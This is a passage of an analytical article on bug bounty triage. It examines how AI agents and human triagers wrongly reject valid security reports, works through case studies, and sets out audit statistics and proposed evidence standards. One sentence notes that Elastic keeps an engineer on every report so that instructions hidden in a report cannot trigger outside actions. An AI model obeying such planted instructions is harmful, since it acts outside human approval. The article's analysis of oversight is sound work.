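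A mistake can be corrected only if somebody notices it. Lee calls feedback from researchers who disagreed with a decision one of the biggest drivers of HackerOne's accuracy improvements. When a researcher gives up instead of objecting, the wrong verdict stays on file and can count as precedent.

Wrong verdicts may also affect other companies' AI systems. Bugcrowd says some security companies appear to be sending it thin reports from multiple accounts to train their own systems on the verdicts. If Bugcrowd wrongly rejects one of those reports, the sender's system may learn not to report a real type of flaw.

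## Valid reports that were rejected

Well-documented cases of an AI system closing a valid report are hard to find. Several cases of triagers mistakenly closing valid reports are public, but neither the researchers nor the companies involved blamed AI. The surviving messages mostly suggest human error. These cases are still useful for judging automation, because an AI system with the same rules and documents can make the same mistakes.

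### Why AI mistakes leave little trace

HackerOne's AI has closed reports in large numbers only since the summer of 2026, so mistakes have had little time to surface. Reports also start out private under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, and rejected ones usually stay private.

Outside the bounty platforms, disclosure rules usually set a deadline after which the researcher may publish, whether or not the company has acted. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026) points out that the platforms have dropped this deadline. It compares four platforms and rates HackerOne's policy the friendliest to researchers, but finds that the policy's opt-outs still let a company stay silent indefinitely.

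HackerOne's *Agentic Validation* confirms that researchers don't see the AI recommendation behind a person's decision, so even those who go public may not know whether AI was involved. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that AI systems rarely reject valid reports.

### Lovable's outdated documentation

The most serious recent case involves Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds apps from written requests. Its users could mark a project as public, which originally let anyone read the source code and the user's whole conversation with the AI. Many users thought "public" applied only to the finished app, so Lovable removed that access during 2025. In February 2026, the company accidentally restored it while changing its servers. Any Lovable user with a link to a public project could again read its code and chats. People sometimes paste passwords into these chats.

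The first report arrived through HackerOne on February 22, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). HackerOne's triagers closed it and several later reports without passing them to Lovable's security team, relying on Lovable documentation that still listed public chats as intended behavior.

On April 20 the researcher @weezerOSINT described the problem publicly, and Lovable fixed it within two hours. The data had been exposed for 76 days, 57 of them after the first report.

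In The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026), the researcher @weezerOSINT says that a report filed on March 3 was marked as triaged, which normally means accepted, and that later reports were closed as duplicates. This account is hard to reconcile with Lovable's statement that HackerOne closed every report without escalating it.

Lovable at first denied having a data breach. It later apologized, blamed its own documentation for the closures and began reviewing all its reports again. It also promised to update the triage documentation whenever a product change affects access to user data.

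Neither account establishes whether a triager ran the reproduction steps, but doing so might not have helped. The chats would have opened, just as the documentation led the triagers to expect. The triagers would have rejected the reports even if they had believed everything the researchers said. The rejections were wrong because the rule behind them was out of date. Splunk's stricter system could have made the same mistake, since Nitu accepts documentation as proof that a product is working as designed.

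Several researchers had independently complained about the same "intended" behavior, which was a better clue. Someone could have asked Lovable whether it still intended that behavior.

Lovable doesn't mention AI in its account of the closures, and its plan to retrain the triagers suggests that people made the decisions. By that February, HackerOne had added an AI agent that recommends verdicts, so an AI recommendation may have influenced the decisions, but nobody has alleged this.

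### Opera's key tool and the missing test

The security researcher Joshua Rogers had several valid reports rejected in 2025. *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories* (Rogers, 2025) is a one-sided account, and Rogers openly despises bounty platforms after two years of handling the browser company Opera's own program. But it quotes the triagers' messages at length, and several of the companies later fixed the flaws.

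One report concerned ssh-key-authority, a free tool from Opera that copies employees' login keys to the servers they are allowed to use. Using an AI code scanner, Rogers found that an ordinary user could edit the access rules of a group someone else ran, which could let the user take over any server the tool managed. The report listed the requests to send and the change to look for.

Bugcrowd's triager closed the report, saying they could not reproduce the flaw. When Rogers objected, the triager replied that there was "no proof of exploit, or demonstration of this working." Rogers asked whether anyone had tried the steps and was told to provide a video.

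Rogers believes the triager never installed the tool, which needs a database and a separate directory of user accounts. That seems likely, because the triager kept asking for more proof and never described a failed attempt, but Bugcrowd didn't confirm it. A video would have been poor evidence anyway because, as Rogers points out, a researcher can stage one on their own computer.

Opera's developer fixed the flaw and published a security advisory, and Rogers sent Bugcrowd the code change as proof. Bugcrowd still refused to accept the report. It replied that the change had been proposed before Rogers submitted the report, about six and a half hours earlier by its timestamps. This complicates Rogers's account, in which the developer got involved only after the rejection, but the flaw was still real.

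Opera finally decided that the tool was outside its program's scope and paid nothing. Bugcrowd reclassified the report as informational, which raised Rogers's score for it from −1 to 40 points.

Bugcrowd could therefore have refused a bounty from the start without testing anything. But the reason it gave mattered, because a company that sees "cannot reproduce" is likely to conclude that there is nothing to fix, while one that sees "out of scope" knows that the flaw may exist and can look into it.

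### A report that linked to its own fix

Rogers also reported a flaw in software from Auth0, a login service owned by Okta. The flaw let an attacker add settings to a login request, for example to change which permissions an app asked for. Okta's developers had already fixed the flaw, and the report linked to the fix.

Bugcrowd closed this report as not reproducible too, saying Rogers had not provided enough information. The message reads like a standard text and doesn't describe any test. If the triager did try the steps on the repaired version, the steps would have failed because the flaw was already fixed. But the triager could have learned that the flaw had been real without running anything, because the developers described the linked change as a fix for this security issue.

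Rogers protested, an Okta employee reopened the report, and Okta paid $1,500.

### Misjudging what an attacker can do

Bugcrowd's triager raised a different objection to an earlier report about the same Auth0 software. Rogers had found that the software could mix up two people using a website at the same moment and give one access to the other's account. The triager accepted that the software "may be vulnerable" but thought an attack impractical, because the attacker would have to know exactly when the victim was logging in.

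Rogers replied that an attacker didn't need a particular victim and could send requests until somebody logged in. The triager then threatened to mark the report Not Reproducible unless Rogers demonstrated the attack on video, although the dispute until then had been about whether the flaw could be exploited. Bugcrowd moved the report forward after someone from Okta stepped in. Okta paid $1,500 for this flaw too, after Rogers's blog post about it reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News.

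Microsoft and the person who sent it a report about Azure, its cloud service, still disagree about the report. Their dispute is about what access the attacker had to begin with. The report went straight to Microsoft instead of through a bounty platform. Azure customers can run applications on groups of servers called clusters. An employee with the Backup Contributor role can manage backups but has no rights inside a cluster. According to O'Leary (2026), in *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup*, such an employee could switch on backups for a cluster, which made Azure give the backup service full control of it. The employee could then use the backups to extract secrets or plant malicious software.

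Microsoft rejected the report in April 2026, saying that the attacker already had administrator access. That would be a good reason if it were true, and Elastic's system checks for it in the second of its three exploitability questions. O'Leary says it was false, because the employee gained that access through the attack.

Three days later CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, validated O'Leary's finding. It closed the case in May, citing the rules on who may assign an official CVE number. Microsoft had recommended against assigning one and, according to O'Leary, had dismissed the report as AI-generated. Using AI to write a report doesn't affect whether the attack it describes works.

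When O'Leary tried the attack again on May 12, Azure now blocked it and required additional permissions. Microsoft told the news site BleepingComputer that the original behavior was expected and that "no product changes were made" (Sharma, 2026, *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*). CERT/CC's validation and the new error messages favor O'Leary's version. Microsoft could have checked its objection by following the steps from a new account with only the Backup Contributor role, but it's not clear whether anyone did.

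### A scope rule read too literally

Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. Rogers reported three flaws in Next.js through HackerOne, each of which supposedly let an attacker take down a server with one small request. The triager closed the reports as out of scope under a rule that excluded "any activity that could lead to the disruption of our service."

Such rules are normally meant to stop researchers from overloading a company's own website. Rogers had reported faults in software that other companies run on their own servers, and could demonstrate them without touching Vercel's servers. Elastic's rule on single-request crashes avoids this confusion.

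A Vercel employee reopened the reports, told HackerOne's analysts to ignore the rule temporarily, and admitted inviting Rogers to the wrong program. Vercel had a separate program for its open-source software. A triager then asked for the exact commands to run the proof of concept. Rogers supplied them and later a complete test project, but eventually stopped answering. Vercel hadn't confirmed the flaws by then, so although the rule was misapplied, the reports may not have been valid.

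### A duplicate that wasn't one

Rogers reported to Huntr, the bug bounty platform for AI software, that an attacker could get around a security control in AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents. Within hours, Huntr closed the report as a duplicate and published it in full while the flaw was still unfixed. Rogers insists that the report was not a duplicate.

Rogers contacted AutoGPT's developers directly, and they fixed two flaws, published advisories and ended their contract with Huntr. Rogers doesn't give Huntr's account or say whether a person or a program matched the reports.

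When triagers close a report as a duplicate, they assume that somebody is dealing with the original. If @weezerOSINT's account is right, researchers who reported a flaw at Lovable were still being told in April that their reports were duplicates, even though the flaw remained open.

### How the mistakes came to light

In all these cases, the researcher got a response by going around the triager. @weezerOSINT posted on X, O'Leary went to CERT/CC, and Rogers contacted developers and company staff or wrote publicly about the problem. None of these accounts mentions a platform finding the mistake through its own checks.

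That makes the known cases a skewed sample. Rogers had worked at Opera, had a blog that could attract thousands of readers, and was stubborn enough to keep arguing. A newcomer with the same report might have accepted the first verdict. Reputation may also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases.

Some valid reports are blocked before they can be reviewed. Apple now limits how many open reports a researcher may have because it receives so many AI-generated ones. The limit initially stopped the security company Bynario from reporting five flaws, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Bynario had found more than 50 flaws in three weeks with ChatGPT's help, including one that let someone with limited remote access to a Mac take full control of it. Apple said that researchers can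 request a higher limit at any time and that it had since contacted Bynario.

### Which mistakes automation could reduce

The cases have different causes, and automation would help with some of them more than others.

| Cause | Case | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody built the test environment | Opera, probably | Fewer mistakes, if the system can install the product and create accounts |
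| Nobody checked the evidence supplied | Auth0, login settings | Fewer mistakes, since software can follow every link |
| The triager misunderstood the attack or its impact | Auth0, mixed-up accounts; Azure | Fewer mistakes if the system tests the objection, but not if it only reads the report |
| The triager misapplied a scope rule | Next.js | The same mistake in every similar report, unless the rule is clearer |
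| The documentation was out of date | Lovable | The same mistake until someone corrects the documentation |
| The platform matched the wrong reports | AutoGPT | Fewer mistakes if the system compares root causes, more if it compares wording |

Automation is easiest to justify where a person skipped a tedious job. A triager with a long queue has little incentive to spend an hour setting up a database and user accounts for one report. Opera could presumably use software to install its key tool for each test, as Elastic does with its own products. HackerOne's exploit agent wouldn't have solved the problem, because the first step in Rogers's report was logging in, which the agent can't do.

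Lovable's case is more worrying for automatic closure, because an AI agent with the same documentation would probably have closed the reports too, and within minutes. It might also have used the first closure as a precedent for closing the next one.

HackerOne's accuracy checks might not have revealed the problem. Lee writes that the company measures its agents against its human analysts and that the agents match or beat them on simple verdicts, but in this case the analysts were relying on the same outdated documentation.

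Once somebody notices such a mistake, though, automation can make it easier to correct. Lovable had to retrain HackerOne's triagers, whereas an agent that consults the documentation for each report would use the corrected documentation for the next one. It could also search for other reports closed under the old rule.

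## Measuring how many valid reports are rejected

The known cases show how triage can reject a valid report, but not how often it does. Two rates measure this. The false rejection rate is the share of valid reports that triage rejects, which is the risk a researcher takes when reporting a real flaw. The error share among rejections is the share of rejected reports that were valid, and testing every closed report would give this figure.

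Neither rate can be calculated from overall accuracy alone. Suppose three systems each judge 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid, and each is right 90% of the time. Each system makes 100 mistakes, but they differ in how many valid reports they reject and how many invalid ones they accept.

| The 100 mistakes | False rejection rate | Error share among rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invalid reports accepted | 0% | 0% |
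| 50 invalid reports accepted, 50 valid reports rejected | 20% | 7% |
| 100 valid reports rejected | 40% | 12% |

AWS published separate rates for false alarms and missed flaws for this reason. Much other work doesn't separate the two kinds of error. *Narratives Mislead* criticizes earlier studies of severity scoring for reporting how often models were wrong but not whether they rated severity too high or too low.

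The error share also depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that are valid. If *v* is the base rate, *f* the false rejection rate and *c* the share of invalid reports that the system rejects, the error share among rejections is:

*vf* / [*vf* + (1 − *v*)*c*]

### GPT-5's results in a more realistic queue

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether disclosed HackerOne reports were valid. It rejected 8.8% of the valid reports and 27.5% of the invalid ones. Of its rejections, 66% were wrong, largely because 86% of the sample was valid. At the same rates, in a queue of 1,000 reports with 250 valid ones, roughly HackerOne's mix in March, GPT-5 would reject 22 valid reports and 206 invalid ones. About 10% of its rejections would be wrong.

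The table repeats the calculation for the study's other models and for a rule that rejects everything.

| Method | False rejection rate | Accuracy, 86% valid | Error share, 86% valid | Accuracy, 25% valid | Error share, 25% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 79% | 68% | 54% | 10% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 4% | 88% | 39% | 56% | 3% |
| Reject everything | 100% | 14% | 86% | 75% | 25% |

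In the more realistic queue, GPT-5's accuracy roughly halves, but its rejections are far more likely to be correct. Rejecting every report would be more accurate than using any of the three models, even though it would discard every valid report.

These calculations assume that each model would reject the same shares of valid and invalid reports in a live queue as in the study. Those shares might differ, because live queues contain crude spam that is easier to reject than the invalid reports companies choose to publish, but also polished AI-written reports that may be harder to reject. The rates varied a little even within the study. Across all 9,942 reports, GPT-5 rejected 32% of the invalid ones, which would lower the error share in the realistic queue to 8%.

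### HackerOne's comparison with its analysts

Lee says that HackerOne's agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on less complex verdicts. Even if this is true, the share of valid reports that the agents reject may still be unknown.

Lee doesn't explain how HackerOne decided which verdicts were correct. HackerOne can't have judged them against the same analysts' verdicts, because the analysts would then have scored 100% and the agents could not have beaten them. Perhaps senior staff rechecked a sample, or perhaps HackerOne counted a verdict as correct if nobody overturned it. In the second case, a valid report that was rejected would count as correctly closed if its finder gave up.

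It's also unclear who chose the cases. The agents close reports they classify as clear-cut, and clear-cut reports are easy for people too. A fair comparison would give the same reports to analysts, without showing them the agents' verdicts. An agent may also classify a report as clear-cut because it is confidently wrong about it. For example, an agent that assumes every modern shop checks who owns an invoice might find nothing complex in the invoice report.

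Some wrong closures do more harm than others. Closing spam as Not Applicable is a mistake, but it leaves no flaw unfixed, whereas closing the invoice report that way leaves customers exposed. If HackerOne scores the choice of closing state, each counts as one error, so an agent could beat the analysts by labeling invalid reports more accurately while rejecting more of the valid ones.

Lee publishes no accuracy figure, sample size or count of wrong closures. HackerOne presumably has these numbers, since it expanded automatic closure group by group after comparing the agents with a baseline. For HackerOne's published benchmarks, Mazlumoglu and colleagues tested models on findings that its analysts had definitively marked as valid or invalid, which leaves out the doubtful ones. They report that Opus 4.7 was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.6, but not how accurate either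 model was.

A published accuracy figure may not show how many critical flaws a model misses. Bugcrowd says its model identifies critical flaws with "98% accuracy," but if 2% of reports were critical, a model that never labeled any report critical would also be 98% accurate.

### Elastic's 85% agreement

Elastic discloses more than HackerOne. Its reference is its own staff's verdicts on 764 past reports, though it doesn't explain how it selected them.

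An agreement rate of 85% on 764 reports means about 115 disagreements. Elastic doesn't say how many of these were reports that its staff had accepted and the system rejected. If staff had accepted about a quarter of the 764, as in the tuning sample, they accepted about 191. The system could have rejected anywhere from none to 115 of those, which gives a false rejection rate between 0% and 60%. The agreement rate alone doesn't narrow that range, but the tuning results suggest a figure around the middle of it or below.

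Elastic also draws a doubtful conclusion from the 85%. The remaining 15% are the reports on which the system's recommendation differed from a verdict that people had already reached. Elastic describes them as the ambiguous and novel cases, and writes that they go straight to the people best equipped to assess them while the agent handles most of the volume. But a new report has no earlier verdict to check the recommendation against. The system can send a report to an engineer when its second AI reviewer objects, but this catches only the mistakes that the reviewer detects.

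The agreement rate in live use could also be lower without the system getting any worse, because HackerOne's AI now removes obvious junk first. If Elastic's system makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 reports, agreement is 85%. If HackerOne's AI first removes 400 worthless reports that Elastic's system would have rejected anyway, the same 150 mistakes are now out of 600 reports, and agreement falls to 75%. Elastic has promised to publish results from live use once it has enough reports.

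### Why wrong closures stay out of sight

Hardly anyone retests closed reports, so a wrong closure usually stays hidden unless the researcher objects or the program accepts a later report of the same flaw. An attack can also expose the mistake, but only if someone connects the attack to the old report.

Suppose HackerOne receives 47,000 reports a month, as it did in March, and its agents close half of them. If 1% of those 23,500 closures are wrong, the agents reject about 235 valid reports a month. With about 11,750 accepted reports, the false rejection rate is 2%, before counting any valid reports that people reject. According to Rice, 32% of validated flaws in March were of high or critical severity. If the same were true of the wrongly closed reports, about 75 of the 235 would be that serious. The number would probably be lower, since agents are supposed to close only simple cases.

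If 1% of closures are wrong, 30% of the affected researchers object, and every objection succeeds, HackerOne learns of about 70 mistakes a month and sees an error rate of 0.3%. It would see the same rate if 3% of closures were wrong and only 10% of the affected researchers objected, but the agents would be rejecting 705 valid reports a month instead of 235. A fall in successful objections can therefore mean that the agents have improved or that researchers have stopped objecting.

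Some researchers can contest a rejection more easily than others. According to Lee, commenting on an automatically closed report sends it back to a person. Formal mediation, in which HackerOne steps into a dispute, is open only to researchers with a Signal above zero, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*. HackerOne won't mediate over a report that closed more than three months ago, and researchers who abuse the process lose access to it. Newcomers with no record can't use mediation, so wrongful rejections of their reports are probably less visible than those of established researchers' reports.

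Other common measures have the same problem. Nitu counts changed verdicts and reopened cases at Splunk, but these include only mistakes that somebody noticed. HackerOne asks researchers and customers to rate its triage from one to five, according to its guide. A researcher may give the lowest rating because triage rejected a real flaw or because it rejected a fake one.

Each time a platform accepts a report, it could search its closed reports for earlier ones about the same flaw, and so find some of the valid reports it rejected. This would have found the earlier invoice reports once a later one was accepted, but it can't find rejected reports of flaws that nobody reports again.

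### What a random audit can establish

An auditor can estimate how many valid reports are rejected by drawing closed reports at random, testing their claims, and counting how many were valid. This works even if no one objected to the closures. Every closure needs an equal, or at least known, chance of selection, because a sample of disputed closures would contain too many errors and a sample of the closures the agents were most confident about might contain too few.

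Suppose an auditor tests 300 closures and finds no errors. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample of *n* closures contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If the auditor finds three errors in 300, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

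The precision of an audit depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the queue, so HackerOne can estimate the error rate among 23,500 closures with 300 tests almost as precisely as among 5,000. At Elastic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per report, 300 tests take 150 to 300 hours. A large platform can spare that time much more easily than a company that receives 50 reports a month. An upper limit of 1% on the error rate still allows for 235 wrong closures a month at HackerOne, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an error.

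The same arithmetic limits what small benchmarks can establish. The benchmark on which Prins and colleagues reached 98% accuracy had only 38 cases. If half the cases were vulnerable, a model that found all 19 flaws could still miss up to about 15% of such flaws in general. AWS had people check 100 randomly chosen samples from its benchmark, and they found no wrong labels. That is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but up to about 3% could still be wrong.

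An audit of closures also has to involve testing. An auditor who only rereads the invoice report and finds the agent's reasoning sensible repeats the original mistake. If a closure rests on a rule, such as one excluding a website, the auditor has to check the rule instead.

Auditors won't be able to test some claims because an account is missing or the software has changed. Counting these as correct closures would make the result look better than it is. If 60 of 300 claims can't be tested and the other 240 closures are correct, the audit supports an upper limit of about 1.25% on the rate of wrong closures among testable claims, but that limit doesn't apply to the other 60. The agents' errors may well be concentrated in those 60, since agents also have trouble with logins and unusual settings. Auditing closures within days would at least reduce the number made untestable by software updates.

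### Auditing by type of flaw

A low overall error share can conceal a high one for a particular type of flaw, as Elastic found with cross-site scripting.

Business-logic errors made up 3.1% of the disclosed reports that Zheng and colleagues studied. If closures had the same mix, a random audit of 300 would include about nine of them. If one in five business-logic closures were wrong, there would still be a 13% chance that all nine were correct, and finding no errors in nine would leave an upper limit of about 28% on their error rate. The audit could therefore yield an overall error share below 1% without detecting the problem with business-logic closures.

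An auditor can test a fixed number of closures of each important type and then weight the results by how common each type is. Suppose access-control reports make up 10% of closures. The auditor tests 100 of them and finds eight errors, then tests 200 other closures and finds one. The error rates are 8% and 0.5%, so the weighted total is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.25%. Dividing nine errors by 300 would give 3%, which is too high because access-control reports make up a third of the sample but only 10% of closures.

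The 8% is more useful than the total because it shows where automatic closure should stop. Auditors could also divide closures by, for example, closing state, claimed severity, or whether the researcher is a newcomer. Each extra group needs its own sample, so a small program might audit only the types it considers riskiest.

The mix of flaws also changes over time. In the HackerOne survey that Sprague discussed with Help Net Security, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs. If reports shift toward types the agents judge badly, the overall error rate will rise even if their accuracy on each type stays the same.

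### When the quality of reports changes

Past acceptance rates become misleading when reports get better, as they did at curl between 2025 and April 2026.

Suppose a system always rejects 10% of valid reports and 90% of invalid ones. If it first receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% are valid, it rejects five valid reports, and 0.6% of its rejections are wrong. If it later receives 2,000 reports, of which 15% are valid, it rejects 30 valid reports, and 1.9% of its rejections are wrong. An audit from the earlier period would understate the later losses, even though the system has not got worse.

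If the share of valid reports rises and the system still assumes the old rate, it will wrongly close more of them. A report with evidence that is four times as common in valid reports as in invalid ones has a 17% chance of being valid when 5% of all reports are valid, and a 41% chance when 15% are. A system that closes anything below 25% should keep this report open once the rate reaches 15%, but will close it if it still uses 5%. Elastic's practice of requiring more evidence in categories with low acceptance rates has this weakness unless the company updates the rates often.

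A single platform-wide rate of valid reports isn't enough. HackerOne's valid share may have fallen during 2026, while curl's rose well above its 2025 level. A rate calculated only from last month's closed reports can also be too low, because easy rejections close quickly and valid reports may wait weeks for a decision.

The amount of human work also depends on the mix of severities. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on bug reports about Eclipse, a set of programming tools. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model missed 64% of critical reports. If people reviewed every report it rated "major" or higher, they would catch 95% of the critical ones but would have to read 57% of the study's balanced test set. With the full collection's mix, they would have to read about 74%, so a company that planned its staffing around the balanced test would have too few reviewers.

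### Human verdicts as a yardstick

Agreement with people's decisions is a useful measure only if those decisions were right. Zheng and colleagues looked for bias by pairing HackerOne reports that had very similar text and concerned the same type of flaw but were closed in different states. They ranked the states, from highest to lowest, as Resolved, Informative, Not Applicable and Spam.

The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 of the 259 pairs (60%), and the researcher with the lower reputation did in 25%. The two had equal scores in the other 15%. Excluding these ties, the researcher with the higher reputation did better in 70% of pairs.

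Reviewers may give established researchers the benefit of the doubt, but those researchers may also write better reports. Two reports can have similar text without being equally valid. In the study's main example, two researchers reported clickjacking, in which an attacker loads a website invisibly and tricks visitors into clicking on it. A researcher with 8,342 points reported it to Palo Alto Software, which fixed the flaw. A researcher with 44 points sent a nearly identical proof of concept to Kubernetes, which closed the report as Informative because a click could not change anything sensitive. That reason concerns the website rather than the researcher, and an experienced researcher might have known not to report the issue.

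Reputation also depends partly on the verdicts, because an accepted report adds points. Zheng and colleagues took the scores from researchers' public profiles, apparently as they stood when the data was collected. For a researcher with few reports, one accepted report could decide whether their score is higher than another researcher's.

Zheng and colleagues also compared human verdicts with those of their trained RoBERTa model. Among reports the model rejected, people had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation researchers and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. They interpret this as leniency, but the gap can also be explained by different overall acceptance rates, which their figures imply were about 93% for the high-reputation group and 79% for the low-reputation group. If the high-reputation group's overall rate had also been 79%, with the model's error rates for that group unchanged,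 the 59% would have been 30%, almost the same as for the low-reputation group. The comparison therefore shows little beyond the fact that high-reputation researchers get more reports accepted, which either skill or favoritism could explain.

If reviewers do favor well-known researchers, an AI system tuned to agree with them can learn the same preference, which will raise its agreement score without making it more accurate. Bugcrowd leaves researchers' profile data out of its training data, which should help, but this doesn't correct verdicts that were already biased. In an audit, hiding the researcher's name and the original verdict from the person who repeats the test would keep both from influencing the result.

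## What human review should require

An audit finds wrong rejections only after they have happened. Having a person review reports before they are closed could prevent some of these mistakes, but companies disagree about which rejections need that review and what the reviewer has to do.

### Where companies keep a person

Elastic has an engineer decide on every report, partly so that instructions hidden in a report can't trigger any outside action without human approval. Elastic considers this its most important safeguard. It argues that the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety" because a person reviews every report, and it expects the AI's analysis to let the engineer decide in minutes.

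Human review protects valid reports only if the engineers catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose 100 valid reports arrive and the AI recommends rejecting 25 of them, roughly the share it probably rejected in Elastic's tuning sample. Elastic would lose five valid reports if the engineers spotted 80% of those mistakes, and 20 if they spotted 20%.

At Splunk, triaging a report by hand can take two or three hours, and a complex one can take five or six. Nitu says the company's AI system is up to 20 times faster, and staff then review its evidence. Splunk depends less on the reviewer's alertness than Elastic does, because its system can't issue a negative verdict without proof.

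GitLab automates acceptance instead of rejection. When HackerOne's triagers have validated a report and rated it Low or Medium, GitLab's software opens an issue for the developers and assigns a security engineer to check the severity score. If the report is worthless, the engineer marks it as a false positive. This is safer than automatic rejection, because people keep working on an accepted report and will probably notice the mistake.

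HackerOne's AI agents close reports that they classify as clear-cut, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. HackenProof may leave even more to AI, since it promises human review of every decision only to customers who choose its hybrid service.

A human reviewer may still reject a report without testing it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lets its staff close an AI-written report without investigating further if it has neither a simple proof of concept that looks workable nor a believable stack trace, which is a record of the functions that were running when the program crashed. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* lists signs that AI wrote a report, including invented function names, irrelevant references to known vulnerabilities and heavy use of emojis. Invented function names are also good evidence against the claim itself, but reviewers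 shouldn't count emojis against it.

Another warning sign on Chromium's list is a proof of concept that modifies the browser to call functions an attacker can't normally reach, but good reports can also include one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes AI-generated tests that modify Firefox to simulate an attacker who has already taken over the isolated process that displays a web page and now wants to break out of it. Mozilla's bounty program has similar rules for outside researchers. A triager who rejected every test with a modified browser would miss real flaws of this kind.

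Mozilla asks for strong evidence that a bug occurs but little evidence that an attacker could use it. Since March 2026, it has required a simple, reproducible test case for a bounty, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). A report without credible evidence gets a much lower priority, so it may wait a long time. Once a test causes certain memory errors, Mozilla assumes the bug is exploitable and doesn't build an attack to prove it. This assumption lowers the risk of dismissing a real flaw and leaves more time for repairs. The approach suits memory errors in browsers, but not the invoice flaw, which causes no crash.

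### The case for automatic closure

An unread report protects customers no better than a wrongly rejected one. Some programs have stopped accepting paid reports because they were receiving too many. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April and told researchers it hoped to resume once better filters existed, according to Computing.

Valid reports can wait a long time when staff cannot keep up. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports a month, 250 of them valid, and its staff can triage 800. After six months, 1,200 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 45 days. The 250 valid reports that arrive in the next month will together wait about 11,250 days.

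Suppose AI had closed 300 simple cases a month from the start, so that no backlog formed, but three of those 300 reports were valid. If each wrong closure leaves a flaw open for an extra year, each month's mistakes add 1,095 days of exposure. By this measure, automatic closure does less harm than the backlog unless more than about 31 of the 300 closures, or 10%, are wrong. If each wrong closure leaves a flaw open for three extra years, the threshold falls to about 3%.

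This is a good argument for automating, but the backlog need not be as harmful as it suggests. A platform can read the most serious reports first, and faster triage does little to protect users if developers then take months to fix the flaw. The threshold is also an average, so agents might meet it by making almost no mistakes with spam while being wrong about far more than 10% of access-control reports.

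HackerOne's results since it expanded automatic closure look good. In October, it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, according to Lee, and it got through about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. HackerOne also hired triagers and began requiring researchers to verify their identity, so these results aren't due to the agents alone. The 92% may also exclude critical reports that an agent mistook for minor ones and closed.

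A filter also has to keep good AI-written reports. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the security company Aisle used an AI agent this year to find three flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

### What HackerOne's own rules require

The researcher who reported the invoice form found an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which a server hands over a record to anyone who supplies its number. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, which apply to programs that haven't opted out, count such a flaw as valid even if the numbers are long and random, because attackers often have other ways to obtain them. A triager in those programs therefore can't reject the report by arguing that nobody could guess an invoice number.

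The flaw is also more serious under the standards than its CVSS score of 6.5 suggests. That score was calculated with the required privilege set to Low because an attacker needs a customer account. If anyone can sign up for an account, HackerOne sets the privilege to None, which raises the score to 7.5, or High. HackerOne departs from the CVSS formula and rates a flaw Critical when an ordinary attacker can read sensitive personal information about a substantial share of users. The invoices show physical addresses, which HackerOne lists as sensitive, so an agent that closed this report as a simple case would be dismissing a Critical flaw.

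The standards cover which flaws count and what they are worth, but not whether AI may reject a report or whether somebody has to test it first. Chromium's guide covers AI-written reports but doesn't address the use of AI to judge reports.

HackerOne comes closest to requiring human involvement in its voluntary guidance for programs. Its *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* recommends that a member of the security team respond within three business days, and an automated acknowledgment alone doesn't count. But the recommendation applies once a report has been assigned for program review. An agent that closes a report within minutes may keep it from reaching that stage, and the program would still be following the guidance.

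### Evidence for each kind of closure

No platform has adopted the standard below, which combines Splunk's demand for proof, HackerOne's rules on which flaws count, GitLab's handling of doubtful reports and the known causes of wrong rejections. An agent can close spam without testing it or involving a human reviewer.

| Reason for closing | Evidence that suffices | Attempted reproduction | Named reviewer |
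|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | The exact rule and the system or flaw it excludes | No | Only if the rule needs interpretation |
| Duplicate | An earlier report with the same cause, which the same repair would fix | Yes, if the earlier report is untested or marked as fixed | Only if the causes might differ |
| Intended behavior | Current documentation and no sign that it is out of date, or a decision by the people responsible for the feature | Only if the parties disagree about what happens | Yes, at the company |
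| No impact | Proof that the attacker gains nothing new | Yes, unless the report itself shows this | Yes |
| Not reproducible | A record of an attempt that could have succeeded | Yes | Yes |

If the invoice form runs on a supplier's website that the shop excludes, an agent can compare the addresses and close the report as out of scope. It should first check whether the researcher combined the excluded flaw with another one, because HackerOne wants programs to judge such a chain by its overall effect. If no rule mentions the website, a person should decide. HackerOne advises programs that want to attract good researchers to add an unlisted system to the published list if they close a report about it as out of scope. The shop should receive the information even if the report is closed, since the form may still expose its customers. GitLab sometimes opens an issue for its developers even when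 a report is out of scope.

Similar wording isn't enough to close a report as a **duplicate**. In an example from HackerOne, a researcher sends four reports about one administration page, and the program should pay for all four because each flaw needs a different code change. If the shop has already marked the invoice flaw as fixed, a new report may mean that the fix failed, and HackerOne treats a bypass of a fix as a new flaw. Someone therefore has to test the new report's steps on the repaired form.

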